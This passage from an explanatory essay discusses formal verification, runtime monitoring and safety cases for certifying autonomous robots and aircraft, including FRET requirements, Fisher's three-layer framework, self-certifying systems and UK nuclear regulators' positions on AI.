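| UC5_R_1.1, with details from a test case | A faulty sensor gives a reading too far from normal, or none; thrust must settle within a maximum time |
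| Contract UC5_R_1 | The requirement in a form that engineers add to the design diagram and check with a model checker |

FRET gives the contract the same name as the requirement, so an engineer can trace a failed check to the sentence it came from. Either the design or the requirement may be wrong, and the method allows engineers to correct either. At the end, they collect the requirements and results in a report. Its form depends on what the regulator wants, and it might be part of a safety case.

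*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 14 requirements grew to 42. The 28 additions came from the test cases and from discussions with the engineers. The work also showed where the original English requirements lacked detail. For example, they mentioned a normal mode and a mode for preventing stalls, but gave no details about when the controller should switch between them.

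Structured English can still mislead people. If a requirement contains no timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so the FRETISH sentence in the table doesn't require the controller to meet its objectives at once. An engineer who wants that has to write "immediately", and somebody reading the sentence as ordinary English could easily miss the difference. FRET displays a diagram of when each requirement applies, which helps engineers notice such mistakes.

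Farrell and colleagues have used the same tool for autonomous machines, including a robot arm for grasping spent rocket stages in orbit. Its developers had almost finished it without writing detailed requirements for verification, so the researchers formalised 20 and based monitors on them. The monitors ran in simulation and on a physical test rig, and detected violations. This is better evidence than the engine study that the method can work for autonomous systems, although the researchers had to reconstruct, late in the arm's development, what it was supposed to do.

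### A driving licence that can be revoked

In the position paper with his five recipes, Luckcuck compares these checks to a driving licence. The skills people must show in a driving test are also some of the requirements for a driverless car. Engineers could formalise these requirements and check that the car's decision-making program never chooses to break them, except where a human driver would be expected to. A monitor could then check the car on the road against the same specification. An authority could revoke the car's "licence" if the car no longer met its requirements, perhaps because of a software fault or a reality gap, such as a road layout that the designers had not anticipated.

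This would be stricter than the human system in one way, because a monitor could check every journey, whereas a driving examiner watches one short drive. Luckcuck suggests the idea only briefly, and an authority would have to settle many details. It would need access to reliable records from the monitor and a rule about how many breaches, and which kinds, should lead to a car losing its licence. Thousands of cars may also run the same software, so if one loses its licence because of a software fault, the authority may have to suspend the others too.

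### Objections to formal evidence

A proof about a model may not hold for the machine. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that if engineers model an aircraft's existing software inaccurately, the results may be useless for certification. They suggest developing the software from the verified model by formal steps, or using the verified program itself, as their BDI agent allows. Either approach addresses differences between the model and the software, but the software may still rely on wrong assumptions about the world, as the dropped objects in the BERT 2 experiments showed. Monitoring can reveal some of these wrong assumptions if the monitor can observe the relevant events.

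Checks on decisions also depend on correct sensor readings, so Luckcuck would add runtime verification. This helps less if the monitor uses the same sensors. If MASCOT's speed sensor read too low, both the safety system and Varanus could miss a dangerous speed. The monitor would need an independent measurement to detect the error.

Many rules are also vague or have exceptions. Some of the Rules of the Air depend on what is likely or what another pilot intends. Webster and colleagues reply that quite a few of the rules are straightforward, and their work on airmanship shows that engineers can formalise at least some exceptions. This reply is fair for aviation but weaker for ONR's broad principles, because engineers have to add much more of the meaning. A proof then shows that the robot follows the engineers' interpretation, but the regulator still has to decide whether that interpretation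 is right.

Verification tools may themselves contain bugs. In a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), Nick Tudor of the software company D-RisQ discussed using DO-330, an aerospace standard for qualifying software tools, to support certification. Engineers can also check the same requirement with different tools. The engine method allows this, since a team can check the design diagram with one tool and a separate formal model with another. The MASCOT study has less protection because it used FDR to check both the design and the recorded events, so a single bug in FDR could affect both checks.

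In *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*, Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) report from the defence company BAE Systems that the steep learning curve of formal methods can be a major obstacle to adoption. Luckcuck accepts that writing specifications is the main bottleneck. His MASCOT model took about 810 lines, including comments, and he says such work can be time-consuming and needs expertise in formal modelling. He argues that using the same specification for both design checks and monitoring partly makes up for the effort.

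O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods*, studied how much work it takes to use formal methods for nuclear control systems. Professional software engineers used commercial tools to develop a system from an informal description. They wrote the system requirements in structured English, then used formal methods for the software requirements, design and code so that tools could verify them automatically. The researchers recorded the hours spent on development and verification, and assessed how much of the evidence could count towards certification under DO-333, the aerospace supplement on formal methods.

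Professional engineers did this with tools that other companies can buy, which is useful because formal methods usually require rare and expensive skills. But the system was a steam boiler from a well-known exercise, so the hours may not show how much work a control system for a working nuclear plant would take. Tudor also co-wrote the paper, and his company makes tools for this kind of work.

AI may reduce part of the work of writing proofs. In 2026, AI agents wrote very large machine-checked proofs, including one of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Making proofs easier to write does not settle whether a specification is right. To get that right, Luckcuck had to ask the MASCOT team what should happen when somebody pressed the pedal.

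## How Fisher's group would certify autonomy, and how regulators have responded

A robot can follow all its rules and still meet a situation that no rule covers, or one where following a rule would hurt somebody. An authority that certifies the robot needs evidence about these situations too. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) proposed a way to organise that evidence. Fisher and Mascardi wrote the paper with Kristin Yvonne Rozier, Bernd-Holger Schlingloff, Michael Winikoff and Neil Yorke-Smith; Luckcuck was not a co-author.

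### Three layers of behaviour

The framework sorts what an autonomous system does into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level responses to the surroundings, such as an autopilot's steering corrections. The rules layer follows written rules in normal situations. The principles layer handles unusual situations, in which the system has to weigh priorities and may break a rule, as pilots do when they use airmanship. The layers don't have to be separate programs, and a simple machine may not need all three. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch itself off when something goes wrong, so its principles layer is trivial.

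An unmanned aircraft needs all three layers. Suppose one is about to crash, and the only empty ground nearby is inside a geofence, a boundary it is not allowed to cross. The autopilot keeps the aircraft under control, and the rules layer would keep it outside the boundary. The principles layer should choose crossing the boundary over crashing into a populated area, and alert air traffic control before the aircraft crosses.

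| Layer | What the aircraft does | Suitable evidence | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactions | Stays under control | Proofs about the control system, simulation, testing | Model checkers often need a very simplified model of continuous movement |
| Rules | Stays outside the geofence | Model checking, theorem proving, static analysis, runtime verification, testing | Somebody has to write the rules formally |
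| Principles | Crosses the geofence to avoid a populated area | Model checking of the decision-making program, a governor that checks its choices | There are few worked examples, and the authors knew of no proposals for testing this layer |

The Rules of the Air study is an example of evidence for the rules layer. For the principles layer, Fisher and colleagues cite an early attempt in which researchers ranked possible outcomes from bad to worse, so that an aircraft could choose between them when no rule applied. They call this ranking simple, so the evidence is weakest for the principles layer, which makes the hardest decisions.

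Separating the layers also helps an authority ask why a system did something. A car might exceed the speed limit because its memory holds the wrong limit, or because it has calculated that speeding up is the only way to avoid an accident. The first is a fault, but the designers may have intended the second. If the decision-making program is a BDI agent, its beliefs and intentions are explicit, so a model checker can tell these cases apart.

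But the law may not make the same distinction. Fisher's group notes that drivers in Germany were not allowed, at the time, to break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation. If engineers proved that a car always speeds up to save a life, they could also be proving that it will sometimes break the law. The framework doesn't define a good decision, so someone with legal authority would have to say which rules can be overridden, and by what.

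### What the framework asks for

When software takes over a job from a licensed human, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with what the licence tests. Luckcuck makes a similar comparison with a driving licence, but Fisher's group works out in more detail what the human test leaves out. A written exam shows that a student pilot can reason about the rules, because nobody can memorise every possible answer. A program might memorise them all, so it should have to apply the rules in realistic scenarios instead.

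Examiners also assume that pilots know passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and that pilots don't want to die in a crash. No regulation requires the operator to keep checking that both wings are attached, because a pilot would notice if one fell off. Engineers would have to identify such assumptions and turn the relevant ones into requirements. They should also look at the cockpit, which is designed for a user with hands and human reaction times.

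Fisher's group wants regulators to specify what a system must do, what it must never do, and how busy it will be. The last is easy to forget, but without it an automated air traffic controller could meet a requirement to prevent all collisions by grounding every aircraft. A regulator could rule this out by also setting a maximum wait for take-off in safe conditions.

Much of this depended on unfinished work. Researchers still had to find ways to specify ethical reasoning and to verify systems that learn. Engineers had to keep the verification up to date as a system changed, and to turn proofs about a design into an argument that would convince a regulator. Regulators had to reconcile the laws of different countries and decide how far to trust the verification tools. Fisher's group acknowledged that authorities were unlikely to certify most of its seven example systems at the time. The framework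 is a plan for gathering evidence, and nobody had yet taken a product through it.

### Systems that check their own certification

Certification describes a machine and its surroundings at one moment, and both will change. In 2018, Fisher, Collins, Luckcuck and nine colleagues proposed a way to deal with this in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*. Their system would check whether it was still operating within the limits that an authority had already approved, and act if it was about to leave them. Despite the paper's title, the system would not issue itself a new certificate.

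To do this, the system keeps a model of itself that describes how each part should behave, for example that a sensor sends 20 readings a second. If the rate drops to 10, the system can conclude that the sensor is faulty. It also keeps a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from the original certification, and engineers build runtime monitors from it. Two more models describe the system's tasks and how it should communicate with people. A BDI agent uses all four models to decide whether to carry on.

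The paper's example is an unmanned aircraft that has to report its status to its operator at least once a second:

□◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The square again means "at all future moments", and the diamond means "at some point within one second". The aircraft's model of itself also describes the antenna:

working(antenna) ⇔ (send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user))

The antenna works if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When sensors detect damage to the antenna, the agent updates its beliefs, and a monitor infers that the aircraft can no longer send its status. The agent then investigates. If only the receiving side has failed, the aircraft can keep reporting and may be able to continue. If it can't repair or work around the fault, it may have to make an emergency landing.

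The monitor's conclusion is stronger than the formula allows. A broken antenna means the aircraft cannot send *or* cannot receive, so the monitor may raise a false alarm. The agent's investigation would catch this mistake, and a false alarm is usually better than a missed failure. But the monitor is part of the safety argument, and even this two-line example contains an error that an inspector would want corrected.

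A regulator might like the proposal because it keeps producing evidence after the machine enters service. Monitors are also simpler than the systems they watch, so engineers can verify them more easily. Fisher and colleagues suggest model checking the whole arrangement in an environment where any part may fail at any time.

Regulators also have good reasons to hesitate. Fisher's group defines certification as a legal judgement by an independent body, but here the machine itself checks whether that judgement still applies. The monitors can detect departures from the original assumptions only if engineers wrote those assumptions down. The group expected to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents that may not give enough detail or put it in a consistent place. It also acknowledged that regulators would have to accept the approach as part of their certification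 process, and that it was still unclear what a certified autonomous system would be.

### A safety case for a robot in a storage pond

In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023), Anderson and Dennis tried to write the kind of argument that ONR expects. Their work builds on the 2021 white paper. They had no suitable real project, so they invented a robot that surveys a pond where spent nuclear fuel lies under more than 10 metres of water. The robot uses both machine learning and symbolic AI. ONR and the nuclear operator Sellafield provided useful scrutiny by commenting on the safety case, but ONR did not approve a robot.

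The main claim is that the robot is adequately safe for its task. It is supported by claims that the designers compared other options, identified the hazards, derived safety requirements, met them, and followed the relevant standards. The argument then concentrates on one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. Anderson and Dennis assume that a collision would expose somebody to less than 2 millisieverts of radiation, and think the same approach would work for doses of up to 20. They offer two ways to prevent a collision.

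The first is to surround the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, a switch cuts the power to the propellers. This is crude, because the robot can't steer around the obstacle, but it is so simple that engineers can predict how it will behave and estimate how often it will fail. The robot's own navigation then only has to be good enough that it doesn't set off the whiskers so often that they wear out or the operator is tempted to disable them.

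The second is to let the robot avoid the obstacle intelligently. An image classifier and a separate sensor, such as sonar, both look for obstacles. If either detects one, a rule-based program decides whether to steer away, reverse or stop. The safety case relies on the separate sensor, whose warning the classifier cannot overrule, and on formal verification of the rule-based program. The safety case makes no claim about how reliable the classifier is. The model checker that Anderson and Dennis have in mind checks the program's actual code but cannot check how long a decision takes, so they would add a timer that stops the robot if it reacts too slowly.

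Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that an operator could use the whiskers immediately. They thought the second method would be feasible in the medium term, as the theory existed but suitable programming languages and tools did not. Their verification framework is academic software that depends on Java, and a safety-critical robot would need a language and operating system designed for safety-critical use.

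This result is more encouraging for robots than for formal methods. The argument that was ready in 2023 works because it does not depend on the robot's decisions, so nobody has to verify them. Formal verification becomes important when an operator wants safety credit for those decisions, perhaps because a robot that stops at every touch is not very useful. The example was also fairly easy, with one low-consequence hazard and a robot that can safely stop. Several parts of the safety case are placeholders for documents that a real project would have to supply.

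### What six UK bodies wanted to see

On 2 September 2024, representatives of six UK regulatory and safety bodies met researchers and industry in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. They came from ONR, the Health and Safety Executive, the Civil Aviation Authority, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Rail Safety and Standards Board. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) reported the discussion in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*. Their co-authors included Dennis but not Luckcuck.

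The six bodies wanted several kinds of evidence, including hazard analysis, simulation, physical tests and compliance with standards. They also wanted developers to state their assumptions, start the safety case early, and show that a person could step in and that the safety system was independent of the AI. Much of this matches the white paper's advice to combine methods and plan for verification from the start.

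Formal methods, however, appear only in the scenarios that the organisers wrote for the discussion. In the nuclear scenario, engineers have formally verified an agent that monitors the robot's safety, and in the drone scenario they use runtime verification. In their reported answers, the bodies call for verification but do not say that any of it should be formal. This does not mean that they rejected formal methods, since the organisers asked about evidence in general, but the workshop does not support the idea that regulators were asking for proofs.

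The workshop also offers a rough test of Luckcuck's 2022 claim that different sectors share the problems of autonomy. Participants from several sectors raised the same concerns, such as how people should supervise a robot, how to explain its decisions, and the lack of suitable standards. But agreement is easier on such broad topics. Abeywickrama and colleagues also kept the answers anonymous and grouped them by theme, so readers cannot compare the nuclear regulator's answers with the aviation regulator's.

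They report that collisions stood out for ground robots, cyber-security for drones, and ageing batteries for nuclear robots. Each breakout group discussed only one scenario, so some of these differences may come from the scenarios rather than the sectors.

The 2020 framework gives a better reason to qualify Luckcuck's claim. Fisher and colleagues rated the level of existing regulation as high for driverless trains, medium for unmanned aircraft and low for home assistant robots. The same problem can also be harder in one sector than another. For example, a carmaker can test its software on the road, but test runs are extremely expensive for a railway. Sectors can probably share design principles and verification tools, but each still needs its own requirements and argument about risk.

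### ONR's position on AI

ONR had been studying AI for some years before this workshop. It commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to review its rules. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard's report, found that ONR's safety principles were strong but the guidance needed interpretation before inspectors could apply it to AI. In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency ran a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which companies and regulators try out a new technology against existing rules. One of its two cases was AI that helps robots work safely in constrained spaces. World Nuclear News quoted the regulators in *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* as saying there was still little established good practice to use as a benchmark.

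In its April 2024 AI policy, ONR said that its goal-setting rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology (ONR, 2024). An operator could therefore offer a proof as evidence, but the policy does not mention formal methods.

How much an operator has to explain depends on what the AI does. If conventional equipment controls the risk, the operator only has to show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm, as with the whiskers. ONR would expect much more if AI performed a critical safety function, but no civil nuclear site was using it for that, so operators had little immediate need for formal evidence about an AI's decisions.

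The policy does support Luckcuck's report that people thought ONR would not readily allow autonomy. ONR acknowledged that some people have preconceived ideas about what it will accept, and that these ideas can keep better solutions out. It also credited the RAIN project with helping operators understand how to structure safety arguments, but did not mention the white paper.

Two more reports for ONR followed in March 2026. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by the consultancy Adelard, divides AI systems into those that inform, those that advise, those with limited control and those with full autonomy. It recommends developing ways to assess the first three before tackling full autonomy. It also draws on a paper that ONR published with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators in September 2024, which sorts AI systems by how autonomous they are and how serious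 a failure would be.

Adelard mentions an alternative scheme that divides systems into reactive, rules-based and principle-based. The scheme closely resembles the three layers in the 2020 framework, but Adelard gives no source for it and uses its own four levels instead. Adelard's 11 research priorities include safety monitoring and alternatives to testing. It doesn't name formal methods in any of the 11, although these two topics could include them.

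In the companion report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard differs from Fisher's group on a more basic point. Fisher and his co-authors want to verify the component that makes the decisions. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component, and would instead justify the safety of the whole system around it. Engineers could show that the rest of the system tolerates the AI's mistakes, that monitors or people catch them, or that the AI prevents more harm than it causes. Unless there is major progress, Adelard expects full autonomy to be limited to uses where every possible behaviour is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

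This disagreement arises partly because the two sides have different kinds of AI in mind. Adelard expects most AI in the nuclear industry to be machine learning, while Fisher's group would give the important decisions to a BDI agent. A verified BDI agent is close to the conventional software that Adelard says engineers should probably use if they can specify the right decision for every input.

There is still disagreement about how many nuclear tasks engineers can describe this precisely. Adelard doubts that anyone could list every safe sequence of actions for a fully autonomous system, so a monitor might notice danger only after it had begun. A model checker can search a BDI agent's choices in advance, but only for the situations in its model. This may be enough for a robot surveying a pond, but the situations are much harder to model for a robot clearing debris that nobody has seen before.

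Both sides accept simpler components that can overrule complex ones. In one of Adelard's examples, a rule-based program or decision tree checks a neural network's decisions for safety, which is very close to what a governor does. The consultants thought the nuclear industry was still early in a first phase of research. They expected ONR to accept the first AI components, for uses with modest reliability requirements, in a second phase lasting one to five years.

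In May 2026, ONR (2026) reported on a further sandbox and concluded that operators could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the existing rules. It said it would share what it had learned about the skills people need, how to provide suitable evidence for AI, and how AI fits into existing safety cases. It was also finishing a handbook for future sandboxes and planned to review the development of the two AI applications after a year.
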